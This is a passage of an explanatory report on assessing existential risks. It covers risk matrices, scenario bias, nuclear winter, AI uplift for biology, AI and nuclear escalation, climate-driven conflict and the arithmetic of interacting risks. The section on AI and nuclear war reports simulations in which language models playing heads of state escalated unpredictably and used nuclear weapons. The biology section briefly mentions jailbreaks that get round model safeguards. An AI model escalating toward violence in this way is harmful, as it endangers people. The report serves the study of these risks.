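Danger B has about 670 times as many expected deaths as danger A, but officials who followed the matrix would deal with A first. A's likelihood is just above the line between two categories, and B's is just below it. The difference in deaths doesn't affect the ranking because both numbers fall in the same wide category.

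Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when the more severe dangers are also the less likely ones, as is usual for catastrophes. A matrix also has a top category for severity. If that category starts at one billion deaths, a disaster that kills one person in eight gets the same severity rating as one that kills everyone.

Anyone who places a danger in the matrix's row for "1 to 10 per cent" has already estimated its probability and then discarded part of the estimate. A critic of calculation therefore cannot defend the matrix by arguing that these errors exist only by comparison with the true expected losses, which nobody knows for existential risks. Ordered categories are safer when the assessor uses them for one feature at a time, such as how quickly a danger could spread, and does not combine them into an overall rating.

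### The pull of a detailed story

Scenarios also mislead in a way that tables of numbers do not, because people often judge a story to be more probable when a detail is added. An added detail can only lower the story's probability or leave it unchanged, since it is one more thing that has to be true.

In a study reported in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times the first group's, even though any future that includes both events also includes the break. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the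 break easier to imagine.

This creates a dilemma for people who warn about AI. A general warning sounds evasive, but a detailed story persuades more people even though that particular scenario will almost certainly not happen. According to the Los Angeles Times, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, said that he needed to get better at explaining exactly how AI would end humanity, but found specific scenarios very difficult to convey.

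Judging a scenario by its plausibility leads to larger errors when the scenario is long. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has a probability of about 3 per cent. A reader who finds every step plausible may think the ending is plausible too. But rejecting one scenario does not rule out the danger, since many other sequences of events could lead to the same outcome.

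Familiarity also distorts judgement. James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones. They worry more about flying than driving, although driving is more dangerous. A panel that picks scenarios by how alarming they seem may therefore choose new technologies over older threats. Numerical estimates based on imagination have the same weakness, so using a probability protects against this bias only if the number has a better basis.

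### Where description works better than calculation

A calculation can cover only the causes that someone has put into the model. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when causes are missing. They showed participants a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked them to divide the failures among its branches. When the researchers removed several major branches, participants should have assigned those failures to "all other problems", but they assigned only a small part of them there. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. An assessor of existential risk is much less likely to notice a gap in her list, because she has no failed civilisations to compare it with. Horizon scanning and the study of vulnerabilities at least give her a reason to keep looking for missing causes.

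Describing a route also shows where someone could block it, even if nobody knows how likely the route is. RAND's four requirements lead directly to defences, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and making sure people can detect large-scale production of dangerous gases. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking a necessary step reduces the risk from that route only, so the assessor must still check for others.

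Scenarios can also allow for how people respond to a risk. Beard and colleagues observe that an assessment may change the risk it describes, because people who take a threat seriously are likely to do more about it. Anyone who gives a single probability has to assume some level of effort to reduce the risk, generally the current one. A set of scenarios can show what would happen if governments acted early, late or not at all.

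Describing a risk is most useful when estimates of its probability are furthest apart. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38 per cent, over a period almost eight times as long. Hubinger and the superforecaster could still agree that an AI should not be able to launch a missile.

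The dispute over influenza research is a more extreme case. The two sides' estimates of the risk of a pandemic differed by a factor of more than ten million, but a laboratory that halves the chance of an infection halves that risk under either estimate.

Beard and colleagues nevertheless insist that assessors need numbers to set priorities, and to weigh one risk against another when a technology can both cause and prevent harm. Suppose safer equipment halves the risk from this research. If an escape would otherwise cause a pandemic once in a thousand years, the equipment prevents one every 2,000 years on average. If it would happen once in ten billion years, the equipment prevents one every 20 billion years. A regulator can use the scenario to decide which equipment to ask for, but she needs an estimate of the probability to decide how much the laboratory should have to pay.

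## How nuclear, biological, AI and climate risks affect one another

Risks that assessors list separately can affect one another. A nuclear war could ruin harvests in countries that took no part, and an AI system could help someone make a pathogen. Some links make a second disaster more likely, some make the first one deadlier, and a few reduce a risk. Cremer and Kemp criticise assessors for treating hazards one at a time. How much this matters depends on how strong the links are. The evidence ranges from a randomised trial to simulated crises in which chatbots play heads of state.

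### From nuclear war to famine

Nuclear explosions over cities start fires. Under the right conditions, these merge into a firestorm, a single huge blaze whose rising hot air pulls in wind from every side. A firestorm may carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. Sunlight warms the soot, so it rises further and stays up for years, making the ground below colder and darker. Scientists began warning of this "nuclear winter" in the 1980s.

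In 2022 an international team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They considered six hypothetical wars that sent between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They used a climate model to estimate changes in temperature, rain and sunlight, then calculated the resulting harvests of maize, rice, soya beans and wheat and catches of wild fish. From these they added up the calories available in each country in the second year after the war. Three of the six wars are shown here.

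| War | Weapons | Soot, million tonnes | People killed directly | People without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

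With 5 million tonnes of soot, the calories from these crops fall by 7 per cent over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since United Nations records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, cropland cools by up to 14.8°C and the calories fall by about 90 per cent.

The number of people without food also depends on what the survivors do. The team assumed that countries stop exporting food, and that people eat all the stored food in the first year and then half the grain they would have fed to animals. They also assumed that each country gives 1,911 calories a day to as many people as possible and nothing to everyone else. Under these assumptions, 47 million tonnes of soot could cause 2.5 billion people to starve. With the same amount of soot, there would be enough food for everyone under the most generous assumptions, which are that people eat all the animal feed, waste nothing at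 home and share food equally across the world.

Food is unlikely to be shared equally, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 even though the world grew more than enough. But the model also omits greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that grow without sunlight, which would save lives, as well as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would cause more deaths.

Other researchers dispute an earlier step, the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the smallest of these wars. They modelled the fireballs and the spread of the fires instead of assuming a quantity of soot, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual estimate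 of 5 million, but almost all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removes it.

When the Los Alamos team left the fires out of their simulation and put 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the upper atmosphere, they got much the same climate as earlier researchers had. The two sides therefore broadly agree about how soot at that height would affect the climate, but disagree about whether fires would lift it that high.

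The climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation used too little fuel and too much wind, and ended too soon. They also pointed out that it omitted the heat released when water vapour condenses above a fire, which helps smoke rise. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner's team tested other amounts of fuel and defended the simulation's wind speed and length, but conceded that the effect of condensation needed more research. They also agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but thought one unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

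Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* that either side could be right, depending on how much fuel burned. When 10 kilograms burned per square metre of city, rain quickly removed the soot and the global climate did not change. When 160 kilograms burned per square metre, in 100 simultaneous fires like past urban firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much of a modern city would burn, which researchers could investigate in peacetime.

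They have not done so thoroughly. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, found that scientists know much less about the fuel in cities than about the fuel in forests. The committee did no modelling of its own. It judged the uncertainty to be greatest about the fires, at the start of the causal chain, and the human response, at the end, and warned that uncertainty accumulates at every step between them.

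The committee also proposed smaller war scenarios for future research. The largest involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the scenario that leaves 5.3 billion people without food. The committee thought a country was more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. The 5.3 billion figure is therefore better read as a very bad case than as a central estimate.

Climate models can also disagree about the details. In the preprint *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) used a Canadian model, new to nuclear war research, to simulate the injection of 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot. They found prolonged cooling and less rain, as others had. But in the smallest case, two months of initial cooling were followed by a summer about 0.4°C warmer than normal before the long cooling began.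 The response was also not proportional to the amount of soot, because doubling the soot put about 2.6 times as much of it into the long-lasting upper layer. Since the researchers placed the soot at high altitude from the start, their results support the predicted cooling but do not resolve the Los Alamos objection.

An assessor can be fairly confident that a large quantity of soot in the stratosphere would cause crop failures around the world, but should be much less confident that a given nuclear war would put it there. An independent United Nations panel is reviewing both questions and is due to report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

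Even the worst war in the table leaves about a billion people with food. On these figures, it would be the greatest disaster in history but would not cause extinction. The model does not cover whether the survivors could rebuild.

### From AI to biological risk

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain laboratory procedures and help people correct mistakes. This might allow someone with little training to do work that once required an expert. The main evidence on what novices can do with such help comes from a single trial. Whether it would cause more epidemics has been assessed mainly through forecasts.

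In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, then revised the estimate assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability. The experts' median answers follow.

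| Assumption | Risk in one year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models under their own control and protect them against "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safety rules. The law would also require sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. Regulators might find that more useful than the estimate of the risk itself, because it could help them decide what to do.

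Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, soon after they answered. Taken at face value, the survey then implied that the risk had risen from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent a year.

But a test score does not show what a person can do in a laboratory with a chatbot's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in the summer of 2025 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The participants worked alone, without protocols from the researchers, on tasks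 that modelled parts of the process of making a virus.

Four of the 77 people with access to the models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

The models did seem to help with some of the work. In the easiest core task, 69 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An analysis of all the tasks together suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because Hong and colleagues chose it after the trial, having seen how few people had finished.

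Participants also had trouble getting correct answers from the models, which often gave wrong details in a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with access to the models came to think them less useful, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within two months. It is weaker evidence about the danger. With only nine successes in the main comparison, the researchers could not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. A determined group might have trained members and more time, but a real attacker would face obstacles that a well-stocked laboratory removes. AI companies have since released much stronger models.

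*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of this result by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the people with models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists' forecast was the least accurate, at 40 per cent, and the superforecasters' was the most accurate, at 16 per cent.

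After they learned the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would put the risk at 0.7 per cent if a future trial found a success rate of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it.

The two surveys are hard to reconcile. The first panel estimated that the risk would rise to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists. AI had done so by the time of the second survey, yet the second panel's starting estimate was only 0.3 per cent, even though its definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. This suggests that experts' estimates of the risk if AI gained an ability are a poor guide to what experts will believe once AI has it, although the panels had different members, so the gap does not show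 that anyone changed their mind. Perhaps the first panel expected a system with such a high score to be more useful in practice than o3 turned out to be.

### From AI to nuclear war

An AI system could make nuclear war more likely without controlling any missiles. It might misread a radar signal, give a leader bad advice, or make one state fear that its weapons are vulnerable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) adds that AI can shorten the time people have to respond. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States, and after officials have checked the warning, a president may have ten minutes or less to decide. Faster analysis could give the president more time to think, or it could lead both sides to believe that they must act sooner.

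Time to think matters because warning systems can give false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, a consideration that was not built into the system. An AI trained on past signals might have rejected the alarm too, but engineers have very few real nuclear crises to train or test one on.

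Operators may also trust a machine too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. Its crew accepted the classification and shot the plane down, killing both people aboard. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) studied this tendency in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too heavily, while those who knew more were more careful. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers might do better.

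Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND described another way one risk can affect another in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). Nuclear-armed states rely on submarines and mobile launchers to survive a first strike and retaliate. If a government fears that a rival can use AI to find these weapons, it may feel pressure to launch early in a crisis. The fear could have this effect even if the technology did not work, because neither side can easily check what the other can do.

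Researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had eight such countries choose from a list of actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran similar simulations with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In 95 per cent of his 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, one intended for the battlefield. One model held back in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when the game had a deadline.

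That 95 per cent comes from simulated crises and does not estimate the chance that AI would start a nuclear war. The researchers chose the crises and included nuclear weapons among the options. No lives were at stake, and a model may continue the story as a thriller or a strategy textbook would. A real leader would also have to consider advisers, allies and voters, and no government is known to have given a language model the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

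Max Lamparth and colleagues ran the same fictional crisis between the United States and China with teams of national security experts and with simulated teams of language models. The two groups broadly agreed on strategy but differed on many specific choices, and the models were sometimes more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made surprisingly little difference, so an officer who used such a model to predict an opponent would learn little about how that opponent's character might affect the outcome.

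These experiments are therefore a good reason to keep models from making such decisions, but they provide almost no information about how likely a war is. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover AI used for warning and analysis, which can give bad information to the person who decides. The Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review of such systems, auditable records, and tests of how well people work with the software.

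### From climate change to conflict, disease and state failure

Few researchers expect heat alone to kill everyone. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp, Chi Xu and colleagues argue that scientists should study how warming could contribute to catastrophe by causing famine, war and disease or by weakening governments. They calculate that about 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. That number would rise to about two billion by 2070 if emissions are high and the population grows rapidly. The affected areas would include seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and parts of two nuclear-armed states.

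Places where a map shows overlapping dangers are worth investigating first, but the overlap does not show that one danger will cause another. A hot country may still guard its weapons well, and a laboratory can have its own power supply.

A year earlier, Simon Beard, Lauren Holt and colleagues had proposed a way to do this in *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*. They were especially concerned about a "global systems death spiral", in which ecological and societal collapse make each other worse. For example, a government that could no longer feed its people might let them clear protected forest, which would dry out the region and ruin more harvests. The paper offered the idea as a framework for research and did not estimate how likely such a spiral is.

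Researchers have studied the effect of climate on armed conflict more than any other part of this chain. Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined the results of 60 earlier studies in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (2013). They found that a shift of one standard deviation towards warmer temperatures or more extreme rainfall increased conflict between groups by 14 per cent on average. The standard deviation here measures how much the weather normally varies in a given place. Halvard Buhaug and colleagues replied in *One Effect to Rule Them All?* (2014) that the 60 studies were not a representative sample and were too different to average.

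In *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict* (2019), Katharine Mach and colleagues brought together 11 experts who disagreed on the subject. Each expert gave estimates in an interview and discussed the evidence with the others. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 per cent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They all considered poverty, weak government and a history of recent violence more important than climate. On average, they gave a 13 per cent chance that 2°C of warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict, and a 26 per cent chance that 4°C would.

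The Syrian civil war shows how hard it is to trace one conflict to the climate. In 2015 Colin Kelley and colleagues estimated that climate change had made the drought of 2007 to 2010 two to three times as likely. They linked the drought to the movement of up to 1.5 million people from farms to cities shortly before the uprising. Jan Selby and colleagues re-examined the case in 2017 and found no good evidence that drought had caused migration on anything like that scale, or that the migrants had played much part in the unrest. Both groups could agree that the drought was severe, but they disagreed about how people responded to it. Researchers studying food after a nuclear war also disagree about how people would respond.

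Nearly all this evidence concerns civil wars and smaller conflicts, often in poor countries. There is very little evidence on whether warming makes war between nuclear powers more likely, which an assessor of existential risk needs to know. India and Pakistan share the rivers of the Indus basin, which depend partly on melting glaciers, and it is easy to imagine a water shortage leading to war between them. But when India suspended the treaty that divides the water in 2025, it was responding to a terrorist attack, not a drought.

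The evidence on disease is also stronger for ordinary harm than for catastrophe. Camilo Mora and colleagues reviewed the medical literature in 2022 and found that climate hazards had at some point worsened 58 per cent of known human infectious diseases and had sometimes lessened 16 per cent. In the same year, Colin Carlson and colleagues modelled how more than 3,000 mammal species will move as the climate changes. They predicted that viruses would pass thousands of times between species that had rarely met before, often near large human populations. Most of these animal-to-animal infections would never reach people, let alone cause a pandemic.

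Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied to *Climate Endgame* in *Catastrophic Climate Risks Should Be Neither Understated nor Overstated* (2022). They argued that scientists already focus too much on scenarios with implausibly high emissions, including the one behind the estimate of two billion people. Kemp and his colleagues answered that catastrophic risks remain neglected, and that severe warming is possible even with lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

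Burgess and his colleagues are right that a result from an extreme scenario should be reported with its probability. This objection has less force against studying how climate change and other risks affect one another, because a fragile society might fail at 2.5°C of warming while a robust one would survive 4°C. For now, an assessor can treat climate change as a risk factor with a modest, disputed effect on conflict within countries. Claims that it greatly raises the risk of extinction rely mainly on scenarios.

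### When a collapse interrupts solar geoengineering

Stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of solar geoengineering, would mask warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it. The reflective particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them for as long as the gases remained, possibly for centuries.

Cremer and Kemp's example of a disaster that stops the flights comes from earlier work by Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra. In *Double Catastrophe* (2013), they described what would follow:

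1. A war, pandemic or other disaster destroys the ability to continue the programme.
2. The particles fall out of the air within a few years.
3. The warming they had masked returns much faster than it would have built up without them.
4. The survivors of the first disaster face a rapidly changing climate when they are least able to adapt.

Climate models support the second and third steps. Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira found in 2007 that warming after a sudden stop to geoengineering could be up to 20 times as fast as it was that year. In 2013 Andy Jones and colleagues compared 11 climate models in which geoengineering ended after 50 years, and temperature and rainfall rose quickly in all of them. Warming that geoengineering had held off for decades would arrive in one or two, leaving farmers and ecosystems much less time to adjust than if it had been gradual.

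The first step is harder to assess, because nobody has built such a programme. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in *The Risk of Termination Shock from Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that governments could make a lasting interruption unlikely. Temperatures would rise only slightly if flights resumed within months, and several countries could keep spare aircraft and equipment. A programme that masked only a little warming would do little harm even if it stopped for good.

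This works well against strikes, sabotage and ordinary political disputes, but less well against disasters that disable many countries at once, which matter most here. Parker and Irvine's advice would still help, since a programme spread across several continents could survive a war that destroyed one of its bases.

If a nuclear war sent enough soot into the stratosphere, the Earth would first cool, even as the reflective particles disappeared. The warming caused by their loss would emerge when the soot cleared several years later. Farmers who had survived by switching to cold-tolerant crops would then have to switch again. No experiment can test this combination, but each part of it follows from the models already described.

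The double catastrophe is an example of response risk, but it does not show that geoengineering is a mistake. Without geoengineering, the world would already be hotter when the war or pandemic struck, and some of the conflicts that lead to war might be more likely. Whether the world would be safer with geoengineering depends on how much warming the programme would mask and for how long. Interrupting a small, temporary programme would do much less harm.

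### Links that lower risk

Something that poses one danger can also reduce another, which is easy to overlook when looking for ways that dangers make each other worse. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used AI to search existing medicines for a possible COVID-19 treatment and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug. A British trial with more than 8,000 hospital patients later found that 12 per cent of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 14 per cent of those who did not. Doctors might have found the drug without AI, and it would not have stopped the pandemic. But the trial provides more direct evidence of lives saved than anyone has of deaths caused by AI in biology.

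AI could also reduce the risk of nuclear war by recognising false alarms. Nobody can yet say whether this benefit would outweigh the mistakes AI introduced, because governments do not publish how well their warning systems perform.

Nuclear weapons may reduce one risk factor, war between great powers. Many strategists believe that fear of retaliation has prevented such a war since 1945, but the record is too short to prove it. The statistician Aaron Clauset compared the period with wars since 1823 in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). He found that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out clearly from chance. Even if deterrence makes great-power war rarer, the weapons it relies on would make any such war far more destructive.

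Knowledge of one danger can also lead people to reduce another. Mikhail Gorbachev said after he left office that scientists' warnings of nuclear winter had encouraged him to seek disarmament. This is one person's memory, and he had other reasons to cut military spending. If his account is accurate, the research made a nuclear winter less likely, whether or not its soot estimates were correct.

Some links between risks are helpful but too small to matter. The lockdowns of 2020 sharply reduced pollution for a few months, but Piers Forster and colleagues calculated that the direct effect would be only about 0.01°C of cooling by 2030.

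### How well each link is established

The ratings below show how strong the evidence is that a link exists and has a substantial effect, not how likely a catastrophe is.

| Link | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Soot in the stratosphere causes cooling and crop failure | Several climate models, crop models | Strong for large amounts of soot |
| Nuclear war puts enough soot there | Fire simulations that disagree | Disputed, and dependent on how much of a city burns |
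| AI helps novices with laboratory work | One randomised trial with models of mid-2025 | No significant effect on the main outcome, probably a small benefit |
| AI makes a large epidemic more likely | Expert forecasts | Weak, and the forecasts are hard to reconcile |
| AI makes nuclear war more likely | Past false alarms, an experiment on trust in AI, simulated crises | Plausible, but with no usable estimate of size |
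| Warming increases conflict within countries | Statistical studies, structured expert judgement | Moderate, with a small effect compared with other causes |
| Warming makes war between nuclear powers more likely | Scenarios | Weak |
| Warming worsens infectious disease | Medical literature, models of animal movement | Strong for many existing diseases, weak for pandemics |
| A collapse interrupts geoengineering and warming returns | Climate models for the warming, scenarios for the collapse | Strong for the warming, speculative for the interruption |
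| AI helps to treat a new disease | A randomised trial of one drug | Strong for that drug, unknown for future pandemics |
| Nuclear weapons prevent great-power war | The historical record since 1945 | Disputed |

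## Adding up risks that interact

Adding separate estimates of each danger gives a fair approximation of the total risk when the dangers are small and unconnected. When the risks are large, the sum is too high because it counts a century with two disasters twice. If one disaster makes another more likely or more harmful, the sum can be far too low, and relying on it can lead an assessor to try to prevent the wrong danger.

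### Four kinds of link

Disasters can combine in four ways, each with its own remedies.

| Link | What happens | Example | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering | One disaster makes another more likely | Bombing damages a laboratory and a pathogen escapes | Moving or destroying dangerous samples when war threatens |
| Amplification | One disaster makes another more harmful | A disease spreads through refugee camps that have no hospitals | Stockpiled medicines and mobile clinics |
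| Common cause | One condition makes both disasters more likely | Hostile governments rearm and stop reporting outbreaks to one another | Diplomacy |
| Weakened recovery | Survivors of one disaster lack what they need to rebuild after another | War destroys the seed and machinery that survivors of a pandemic would have used | Stores of seed, tools and technical knowledge |

A record of past disasters may show that two kinds tend to occur together without showing why. If war triggers pandemics, preventing war also prevents some pandemics. But if hostility between governments causes both, a ceasefire that left the hostility in place would not make a pandemic less likely.

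### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of happening this century, and a severe pandemic has a 5 per cent chance. Either one alone has a 1 per cent chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. If both happen, with the second striking before people have recovered from the first, that chance rises to 20 per cent.

The table compares a version in which the disasters are independent with one in which war raises the probability of a pandemic from 5 to 20 per cent.

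| What happens | Probability if independent | Probability if war can trigger a pandemic | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| War and pandemic | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |
| War only | 9.5% | 8% | 1% |
| Pandemic only | 4.5% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Neither | 85.5% | 85.5% | 0% |
| **Total risk of existential catastrophe** | **0.24%** | **0.525%** | |

The chance of at least one disaster is 14.5 per cent in both versions, but the total risk more than doubles because some centuries that would have had only a war now also have a pandemic.

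An assessor who assessed each hazard separately would multiply 10 per cent by 1 per cent and attribute 0.1 percentage points of risk to war. In the second version, preventing war removes 0.475 points, leaving only the 0.05 per cent risk from the 5 per cent chance of a pandemic in peacetime. This method therefore understates the value of preventing war by a factor of almost five.

Neither triggering nor amplification would have this effect by itself. Without amplification, the two disasters together would lead to an existential catastrophe about 2 per cent of the time, and the total risk would be 0.15 per cent if they were also independent. Adding only triggering raises the total to 0.165 per cent, and adding only amplification raises it to 0.24 per cent. Adding both raises it to 0.525 per cent, an increase more than three times the sum of the two separate increases.

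Shares of the risk also stop adding up to 100 per cent. Preventing the pandemic would remove 0.425 points, or 81 per cent of the total, and preventing war would remove 90 per cent. Both figures are correct, but they sum to 171 per cent because most of the risk requires both disasters, and preventing either one would remove it. A funder who treated the two shares as separate parts of the total would count that risk twice.

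Some measures could also reduce the risk without preventing either disaster. Securing laboratories so well that war no longer made a pandemic more likely would return the total to 0.24 per cent. Help with recovery could achieve slightly more. The table's 1 per cent for a single disaster could reflect a 10 per cent chance that civilisation collapses, with one collapse in ten being permanent. Its 20 per cent for both disasters together could reflect a 40 per cent chance of collapse, with half of collapses being permanent. If stores of seed and tools kept the permanent share at one in ten even after both disasters, the total would fall from 0.525 to about 0.2 per cent.

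A common cause is harder to notice, because it need not change the overall probability of either disaster. Suppose that war cannot trigger a pandemic, but that there is a 20 per cent chance of deep hostility between the great powers, which would raise the chance of war from 5 to 30 per cent and of a pandemic from 3 to 13 per cent. The overall probabilities are still 10 and 5 per cent, so an assessor who had only these would assume independence and calculate a total of 0.24 per cent. The correct total is about 0.31 per cent, because the chance of both disasters happening is 0.9 per cent instead of 0.5. Ending the hostility would reduce the total to about 0.11 per cent.

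### Ord's risk factors

Toby Ord's concept of a risk factor deals with the gap between war's 0.1 points in the tally and the 0.475 points that preventing it would remove. He measures a factor by how far total existential risk would fall without it:

contribution = P(catastrophe) − P(catastrophe if the factor were removed)

Ord thinks that eliminating the possibility of war between great powers this century might reduce total existential risk by as much as a tenth. He estimates the total at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points. That is about 17 times the 0.1 per cent he gives to nuclear war as a direct cause, and far more than he gives to all natural risks combined. An assessor who used only Ord's list of direct causes would rank war near the bottom, although Ord considers it one of the most important things to prevent.

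Ord reached the figure of one tenth by judgement rather than with a model, and it overlaps with his other estimates. If war between great powers would lead governments to deploy AI recklessly, his 10 per cent for AI already includes the resulting danger, so adding 1.7 points for war to the total would count that danger twice. The risks from direct causes can be added, approximately, but the estimate for a risk factor measures only how much removing that factor alone would reduce the total risk.

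Cremer and Kemp argue that Ord separates direct risks from risk factors too sharply, and the worked example partly supports them. War is both in that example, since it contributes 0.1 points directly and the rest through the pandemics that accompany it. The formula works equally well for both, so an assessor could apply it to everything on her list and drop the distinction.

### Combining large risks

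Even unconnected risks do not quite add up. If two independent dangers have probabilities r₁ and r₂, and either would be an existential catastrophe by itself, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

Two independent risks of 50 per cent give a total risk of 75 per cent, not 100. Removing one of them lowers the total by only 25 percentage points, since the other may still destroy humanity. Removing the other as well lowers it by a further 50. When risks are this large, dealing with one makes it more worthwhile to deal with the next.

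A link between such dangers can even lower the total risk. If the two disasters, each with a 50 per cent chance, always happen together, the total is 50 per cent, and if they never do, it is 100 per cent. It is better for fatal disasters to coincide because humanity can go extinct only once. The links in the worked example raise the risk because people would probably survive either disaster alone.

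The formula also gives a reason to prioritise the larger risk. Cutting r₁ by one percentage point lowers the total by 1 − r₂ points. If one risk is 20 per cent and the other 1 per cent, cutting the larger by a point lowers the total by about 24 per cent more than cutting the smaller by a point. With Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics, the advantage is only 8 per cent. Ord had already noted that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are very close to zero, and Elga, Zhu and Griffiths agree.

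An assessor can ignore this correction for most purposes. Ord intends his estimates only to "show the right order of magnitude", a caveat quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. If his 10 per cent estimate for AI risk could as easily be 3 or 30, an 8 per cent correction to the value of reducing that risk does not matter.

### Martin and Pindyck's proof

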